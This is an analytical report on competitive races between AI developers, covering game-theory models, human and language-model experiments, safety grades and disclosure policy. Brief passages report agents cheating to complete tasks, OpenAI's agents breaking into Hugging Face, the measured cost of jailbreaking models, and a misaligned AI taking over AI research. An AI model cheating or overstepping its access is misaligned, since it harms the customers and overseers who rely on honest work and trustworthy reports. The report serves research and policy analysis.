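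In the 2013 model, the leader takes less care when a rival is close if capabilities are public, while the weakest teams take the least care if capabilities are private. Comparing companies at a single moment can hardly separate these cases, because the second team plans to take less care than the leader even when capabilities are public. But the model predicts different changes over time. If capabilities are public, the leader should become less careful as a rival catches up. If they are private, a team's care depends on its own strength, so a weak developer should become more careful as it improves.

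### A race in many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers who start level. To finish, each developer must complete *W* steps, playing either SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. A developer that plays SAFE pays for precautions and advances one step, while one that plays UNSAFE avoids that cost and advances *v* steps (*v* > 1). The developers share a small benefit from their products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*.

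A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, the risk is halved. This is a private risk, since the rival loses nothing. Customers may also discover unsafe work and refuse to use that round's product.

One of the paper's examples has a race of 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, a speed of 1.5 for unsafe work and a 60% risk of a setback. Each round brings 4 units of product revenue to share, precautions cost 1 unit, and customers discover unsafe work half the time. These are the average earnings per round:

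| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 51 each | A gets 1.8, B gets 60.5 |
| **A is unsafe** | A gets 60.5, B gets 1.8 | 30.6 each |

If both developers are safe, they finish together and split the prize, so each gets 50 per round, plus 2 from sales and minus 1 for precautions. If only one is unsafe, it finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round, plus 1.2 from sales. Its 60% risk of losing everything reduces the expected value to 60.5. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, and both end up with 30.6 when they could have had 51. The risk to each developer alone does not prevent the race here, because the prize for finishing first is so large.

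The range of risk in which this conflict arises follows from two comparisons. The prize is so much larger than sales and costs that one can ignore them. Two safe developers then earn *B*/(2*W*) each per round, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − *p*)*vB*/(2*W*). Mutual safety is better for them when

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

Han and colleagues then ask which behaviour would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more. Roughly, the winner is the strategy that earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer earns *B*/(2*W*) against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*)*vB*/*W* against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Safe play therefore spreads only when

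*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the developers earn most if both rush, and they do. Above 78%, safe play is better for both, and it spreads. Between the two, both would gain from being safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. If unsafe work were three times as fast, this range would run from 67% to 89%. These comparisons count only the developers' earnings, so they leave out harm to the public.

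Some developers in the model start safe and then copy their rival's last move. The threat of being copied often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but here it changes neither threshold. The unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead when the copier starts to match it, so it still wins the prize. In the example, the copier earns about 1.5 per round, slightly less than if it had stayed safe throughout.

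Extra competitors raise the upper threshold, because a single unsafe developer in the group is enough to win the race. A race of a million steps has the opposite effect. The prize comes to only 0.01 per round, so sales matter more and safe play usually spreads. It can spread even when the developers would all earn more by being unsafe. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each per round and two safe ones only 1.0, but each unsafe developer would still gain by switching to safety. A company that expects transformative AI within a few years is closer to the short race, and one that cares mainly about next year's revenue is closer to the long one.

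In this model, a developer gets ahead by being careless, and falling behind does not make any developer less careful. In a race between a safe and an unsafe developer, the leader would therefore be the less careful one, the reverse of the pattern in the 2013 model.

### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

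Each participant ran a company that competed against one other. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

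A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything, depending on the assigned group. A winner who had been unsafe in only some rounds had a proportionally lower risk. Losers kept their small earnings and ran no risk.

Under these rules, even one unsafe step is tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and their expected earnings rise to 99 points.

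The researchers' two main preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. They did play unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, in a group the researchers added later.

Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. This finding, which appears in the paper's title, came from exploratory analysis rather than a test planned in advance, and the evidence for it is fragile. In a regression that controlled for each player's first choice, being a full step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Without that control, it was not significant (*p* = 0.113).

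Both estimates apply only when the two players had been safe in the previous round. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated pattern reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. In simpler regressions that averaged over these situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. The data therefore do not support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

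The payoffs alone could also produce this effect. A player with no hope of catching up cannot win the prize and so faces no setback, which makes an unsafe choice worth an extra 1.4 points. Weak teams in the private-information version of the 2013 model are careless for a similar reason. But the experiment included only private risk, and a real laggard would still suffer from a shared catastrophe.

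A clearer pattern was that the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This finding was also exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as cause and effect, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race. All the groups had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment does not show how much care people would take with less competition.

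Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, which fits the 2019 model and is expected when unsafe steps are longer. Carelessness can put a player ahead, and being behind may encourage carelessness, so a simple comparison of winners with losers cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the two-player game with seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared 60 records of play from each model with the play of 340 people from the original experiment.

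| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models differed greatly from one another, but most played in far fewer ways than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, both of which began with a safe round on each side, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. They also found that people's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, whereas the best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

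Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last, much like the people described in the title of the first study. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it made them more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85% of the time, whatever its position.

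Some models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The whole study is exploratory, and its results are better evidence about these models and prompts than about how an AI company's managers would behave.

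### The safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the experiment with people, has graded AI companies on safety since December 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the overall score is the average of the six areas. The last column gives each company's place on the Arena ranking in March 2026, a few months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

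| Company | December 2024 | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Arena place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | 2.28 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 | Below 4 |
| Z.ai | D | D | D− | 0.88 | Below 4 |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 | Below 4 |
| xAI | D− | D | F | 0.65 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 | Below 4 |
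| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Below 4 |

The three companies with the best grades were all near the top on capability, and most of those further behind did much worse. xAI is the exception, since it was second on the Arena and seventh on safety. The safety index also left out Moonshot AI, which had the third-best model on Epoch AI's index by August. Even the best grades are poor. The highest grade for preparing for extreme risks from future AI was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

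Meta rose from sixth place to fourth as its models recovered from a weak 2025, which fits the private-information case, where a stronger developer takes more care. It published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests, though approaching legal deadlines gave it another reason to do so. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh even though its models were close to the best on the Arena. For the first time, it did not return the survey. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment.

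These changes of rank can look larger than they were, because the companies in fourth to seventh place had all received a D in winter 2025. The July edition also added indicators for serious incidents and for military use. xAI failed the area that includes them, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. Some of its fall may come from the new indicators, although the incidents were serious.

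Companies also score higher on the index for disclosing more. One of its six areas is information sharing, which includes whether a company answered the institute's survey. Leaving that area out changes little. The average of the other five letter grades is 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, and every other company averages 0.7 or less. But most of the other areas also depend on what companies publish, so a careful company that published little would still score badly. In the area closest to actual results, which covers benchmark tests and recorded harms, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, ahead of Meta's D−.

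A company can rank high and still lower its standards. The four companies with the best grades are also the four whose pause pledges the reviewers thought had weakened. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also dropped earlier bans on military use, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Anthropic kept some limits and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

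### How much it costs to break the safeguards

Attacking the models directly avoids most of the problem with disclosure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as a method that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It ran the same automated attacks on every model.

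xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The most expensive models to break were thus at least 240 times as costly as the cheapest.

This puts the four companies in nearly the same order as the institute's grades. It also shows that the two leaders kept up an expensive precaution while they were almost level with each other, so a close rival had evidently not pushed either into giving it up. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and Fable 5's were unpopular with many customers.

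The test covered only four models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was several months older than the two that withstood the attacks. The prices are based on an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might spend much less. Strong safeguards against misuse do not show that a company is careful about other dangers, such as a model that escapes its control.

Newer results make Google's weaker safeguards harder to explain by its place in the race. Google led the Arena in November 2026. But *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%.

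Gray Swan also measured how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. Customers have good reason to dislike an agent that cheats, so competition should have encouraged Google to fix this.

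### Other explanations

Many of the developers that trail the leaders release their models' weights, and this alone makes a model easier to misuse. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters that check each request and answer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on safety. A separate index, described in *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), tests closed models through the developers' own services and open-weight models without any separate safety filters. These tests realistically show what an attacker can do, but the results reflect both the decision to release the weights and the effort put into training the model to refuse.

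Developers may release their models openly because they are behind, since a free model can attract users who would otherwise choose a better one. In that case, lagging does make developers less safe, through their business strategy rather than hurried testing. But this cannot explain the results for Grok 4.5 and the Gemini models, which the companies ran on their own servers.

National rules explain some of the remaining differences. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models. Chinese law also relies less on voluntary public documents than American practice does, so the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so they wouldn't mark Chinese companies down unfairly. Still, companies within the same country differ at least as much as countries do. xAI and Anthropic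 are both American but are near opposite ends of the ranking. Mistral, which came last, is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

Money could make a company both more capable and more careful, because it pays for researchers, computing power and outside testers. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, credits investment for stronger safeguards and finds that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. But a company also has to choose to spend its money this way. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world when it received an F in 2024, and Google had far more money than Anthropic for most of this period.

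The priorities of the people in charge fit the record better. Anthropic has come first in every edition of the index, including the December 2024 edition, when OpenAI had the most capable public model, so its relative care did not depend on being ahead. xAI remained near the bottom even when its models came close to the best. But a founder's stated concern about AI is a poor guide to those priorities. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and launched xAI less than four months later.

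## Do warnings and news of a rival's progress make the race more dangerous?

The 2013 model predicts, counterintuitively, that a race usually becomes more dangerous when competitors know one another's capabilities. Teams in the model cannot control what their rivals know, whereas real companies choose what to reveal. A company that warns the public about a dangerous AI model also lets competitors know that it can build one. OpenAI has reacted to news of a rival's progress within a day, but no developer is known to have dropped a safety precaution because of such news. Secrecy is also dangerous, because companies then have to guess how far their rivals have come.

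### A warning with two audiences

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory, A, that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability while testing its AI. If it does, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real, so defenders can act on it, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Although the warning does not disclose how advanced A's research is, it is some evidence of progress, because advanced projects find dangerous abilities more often. A competitor, B, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, for instance by starting a training run early.

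The warning gives B a reason to be careful, because a confirmed danger makes haste riskier for B too. It also gives B a reason to hurry, because catching up is worth more if A is advanced. Two probabilities determine whether B ever speeds up:

- *q* is the probability that a laboratory with evidence of a danger is advanced.
- *u* is the probability of A being advanced at which B would just break even by speeding up after a warning.

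If *q* is greater than *u*, some warnings make B speed up. Otherwise none do.

In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 units by speeding up if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. B also loses 3 units by speeding up, plus another 3 once the danger is confirmed, so *u* is 6/10, or 0.6. Since *q* is 0.7, the condition holds.

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often, because they have a more valuable lead to lose. B's haste costs A 3 units in the example if A is advanced and 1 if it is not. Their silence makes a warning a weaker sign of progress. If B sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that haste would no longer pay. If B never did, advanced laboratories would warn as often as others, and B would gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, B speeds up just often enough that 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves it indifferent. The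 probability that it speeds up after a warning is *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where *b* is what a warning is worth to A and

*b*† = 3 + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (3 − 1)/(*q* − *u*) = 6.6

Suppose that A's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both companies. An accident would cost A 25 units, and the defenders' response makes one 3 percentage points less likely, so *b* is 25 × 0.03 = 0.75. B then speeds up after 11% of warnings. Its haste adds 4 points to the accident risk, which is 10% if A stays silent. The other columns add an outside reward, such as a subsidy:

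| | *b* = 0.75 (no outside reward) | *b* = 4 | *b* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 3% | 18% | 33% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 5% | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which B speeds up | 11% | 61% | 100% |
| Average accident risk after a warning | 7.5% | 9.4% | 11% |

The first two rows count only laboratories that have found a danger. Few of them warn, because checking the evidence and removing details useful to attackers costs up to 12 units.

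A voluntary warning without an outside reward always lowers the accident risk in this model. A would suffer from the accident too, so it warns only if

25 × (0.03 − 0.04*x*) ≥ *k* + *Jx*

where *x* is the probability that B speeds up, *k* is the cost of the warning and *J* is the business A loses to a faster rival. The right side is positive, so the left side must be as well, which means that the defenders reduce the risk by more than B's haste increases it. If they did not, A would do better to say nothing.

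An outside reward removes this guarantee. A small reward still helps, because it prompts laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld, but once *b* exceeds 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. The guarantee also fails if a warning protects A's own customers while B's haste endangers other people.

### How developers reacted to news

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 reached both audiences in Ding's model. A week later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests for security work. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described the release as OpenAI's response to Mythos. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) said the release could be attributed to "Anthropic envy", but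 suggested that the industry was moving towards safer releases of dangerous models.

The dates do not show that the warning changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it had introduced the access programme in February and that its defences were the result of many months of work, and did not mention Mythos. The warning may have affected the date of the announcement, but it cannot have prompted the programme. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out sixteen days after the warning, too soon for OpenAI to have started training it in response. It is unknown whether OpenAI brought that release forward, and Ding agrees that public records cannot settle the matter.

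Giving defenders more access is also different from rushing to build a stronger AI system, which is the dangerous kind of haste in Ding's model. Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the reported danger alone. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If Anthropic gained useful publicity, it received an outside reward, and the guarantee that voluntary warnings reduce risk does not cover this warning.

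DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 drew a stronger reaction. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, so Altman's promise is better evidence of how the news felt inside OpenAI than of a changed schedule. DeepSeek's free app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, so Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) overstate the case when they write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Still, OpenAI was probably reacting more to what R1 revealed about a competitor than to lost business.

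The clearest reaction to news came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It began trying to solve all the open ones that day, encouraged by the rumour and the unusual strength of a new internal model. When its agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started.

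The rumour was exaggerated, so OpenAI had hurried to match a result its rivals did not have. It believed that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. When OpenAI contacted them, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem.

Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had adopted the pair's method and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied it, but both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing about the pair's work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, writes that OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

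This case shows that news of a competitor's progress can change what a developer does on the same day, but it is much weaker evidence that such news reduces safety. OpenAI used a model it was already training and says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation throughout. Still, it ran thousands of agents on an unusually capable, unfinished model less than two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company worried mainly about safety might have waited longer.

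Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed in its announcement of the proof that it already had a "significantly more capable" model. It said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, but any public announcement would also inform its competitors, including Anthropic and Google.

A proper test of the 2013 prediction would need a record of which precautions a developer had planned before it learned of a rival's progress and which it kept afterwards. No developer has published one. Even with such a record, the effect of the news would be hard to separate from the effect of a smaller gap, because a company usually learns that a rival has caught up at about the time it happens.

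### What outsiders could not see in 2026

Rumours matter more when companies keep their best models to themselves. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to Mills' sources. There are no regular figures for the lag between internal use and release, but a few dates give a minimum. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) treats Fable 5 as the public counterpart of Mythos Preview. The real lags were longer, since both companies had these models before they announced them.

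Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, or roughly 1 to 2 points in one to two months. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI in August was 0.8 points, so the hidden differences could easily have been larger than the visible one.

The time lag also understates how much more insiders can do than outsiders. *Model access for third parties*, a post on unequal access to AI, notes that a released model may refuse requests that it would carry out for its developer's own staff. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, that companies had run models internally without the usual safeguards, so published safety tests may not reflect how the companies use those models. Even an outsider who knew how capable an internal model was would not know how carefully the company was using it.

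Staff who use a model before its release may also work faster than their competitors. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that the unreleased Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a new product, so six months may be an overestimate. Liberty asks whether a company can use each hidden model to build the next one before rivals catch up with the last. If it can, its private lead will last even though it keeps releasing models. Patel expects the lag before release to grow, because preparing a model for customers takes work on filters, interfaces and legal questions that doesn't speed up research.

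When capabilities are hidden in the 2013 model, the teams know how uncertain they are and allow for it. A real company that is confident and wrong can make the race more dangerous by guessing too high or too low. Suppose a leader has a true lead of 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. If it knew its lead, it would choose a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Two mistakes are possible:

- It thinks a rival's hidden model has cut the lead to 0.1. It then chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and wins.
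- It thinks its lead is 0.7 and takes every precaution. A rival that knows the true gap can now win with a safety level just under 0.6, and would rather do so than lose.

Either way, the winner is less careful than it would have been if the leader had known the truth.

Secrecy probably encourages the first mistake more than the second. Each company knows that its own internal model is ahead of its public one and can assume the same of its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. Believing that a rival was ahead would be enough. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on clear evidence of a lead, which secrecy also makes harder to obtain.

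### Would more openness help?

Theorists disagree about openness partly because they study different kinds of it. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the 2013 model, argued in 2017 that openness about safety measures was probably beneficial, but that openness about research, source code and possibly capabilities could make a race tighter. Other economists whom Ding discusses, including Kocourek and Kováč (2026), find that news of a breakthrough can discourage a rival from continuing. The effect depends largely on whether the rival thinks it can still catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other within months, so news of a breakthrough is more likely to spur them on than to make them give up.

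Patel wants the law to limit how long companies can keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. Users could then find its faults, and no company could build a large hidden lead. Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such a model is even more dangerous when it is building its successor.

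That reply is only partly convincing. A company might control its own agents and still be unable to stop every customer from getting help with a biological weapon. Public release would also show rivals how strong the leader is and might help them catch up, and both usually raise the risk in the 2013 model. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research. That would keep them from helping rivals catch up, but rivals would still see how strong the leader is.

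*Beware delaying public deployment* supports Patel's concern about internal use. It argues that once a misaligned AI has taken over AI research, blocking its release may come too late. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the American and European rules of 2025 focused mainly on systems offered to outside users and could miss models used only inside a company.

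Confidential reporting might inform defenders or regulators without informing rivals. In Ding's example with *b* = 4, B speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders cuts that share to 8%. It also makes the total reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, because advanced laboratories can report dangers without risking their lead.

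The difference is larger when reporting is compulsory. If a law forced A to publish every danger it found, B would always speed up, and the accident risk in those cases would rise from 10% to 11%. If A had to report them confidentially to the same defenders instead, the risk would fall to 7%. These figures assume that nothing leaks, but rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work reached OpenAI and set off a race for a result they did not have.

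## Can competitors slow down together without being forced to?

In theory, rival developers could slow down together without a law forcing them to, if each would lose enough in a catastrophe and could quickly see what the others were doing. In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading American companies called for slower progress, but by early December they had not agreed on any limit. They had agreed to admit outside evaluators and accept safety audits, which do not limit how fast each company can develop AI.

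Two economic models from the same autumn differ on whether rivals can slow down on their own. In one, two firms that fear a shared disaster can both hold back, as long as each expects the other to do so. In the other, three firms race even though all would gain from a common speed limit.

### Two firms that watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger may grow as that firm's capability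 moves further above the threshold.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both pace themselves, moving at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate.

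To compare that gain with the danger, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as it is under the real, changing danger. A constant rate of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth would, so the firms earn more by pacing together when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

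Below this cutoff, a promise to slow down cannot last, because either firm can break it and earn at least as much as if both raced.

Above the cutoff, both pacing and racing can last. A leader loses more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. It gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth, the full benefit of its own extra progress, while the rival keeps reducing its profits. It will slow down alone only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

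In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The leader is at the threshold, 0.1 units ahead of its rival. It can race at once, or slow to the speed of safety and let the rival catch up, which takes 0.2 periods. The table shows the leader's expected profits as a multiple of its current profit rate. The middle row is Fudenberg and Koh's case, and the other two rows apply the same formulas to other levels of danger.

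| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, rival races on | Leader slows, then both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | Pacing |

At 0.9, slowing down pays if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, but loses money if the rival will keep racing, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. In the 2013 model, by contrast, there is only one possible outcome for a given gap and level of enmity. If real developers are in the middle range that includes 0.9, a public call for restraint could help even without a penalty, because it could change what each company expects the others to do.

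Agreement can also come too late. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing AI remains more capable than the safeguards can handle until safety catches up. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold. By the model's formulas, two equally capable firms will then wait only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold, an excess that racing firms would build up in about 0.12 periods. Beyond that point they keep racing, although they would have kept to a slower pace if they had adopted it earlier.

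Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L* and affects profits and danger only once it is public. A firm could race in secret and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival noticed and began racing too. With the same constant hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts only if *L* is at most about 0.61 periods. If the hazard is high enough to rule out racing, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. These periods cannot be converted into months, but the result gives firms a selfish reason to let outsiders report on their internal models.

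Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing more likely. However, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a "low" danger is one that is low compared with what they earn by racing. It could still be far more than the public would accept.

### Three firms that choose once

Gan reaches a more pessimistic result with a model in which three firms pass through a "takeoff period". The period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research throughout the period. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, every firm keeps a valuable business and one also wins commercial leadership. Finishing the period a year before a rival multiplies a firm's odds of winning against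 that rival by 2.5.

The common rule in the table is the single research share that would earn the three firms most in total.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each firm counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early wins no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
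| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the common rule also made every firm spend 25% instead of 5% of its computing power on safety research, the risk would fall to 4.1%. Research continues even at a research share of 0.06%, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, that share is more computing power than the firm had in total at the start.

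Gan measures the incentive to race by how much safety a firm demands in return for one more month of delay. Let *N* be the number of firms, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a month's head start in the contest and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A racing firm accepts another month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

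With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 8.25%. It has three parts:

- Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25%. This is all that the firms would demand under a common rule.
- Uncounted harm to others accounts for 0.5%. Each firm counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it demands three times as much in return for waiting.
- The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5%.

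How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If each firm first counts all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other. A firm that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds will take three times as much risk for the same chance of beating a rival.

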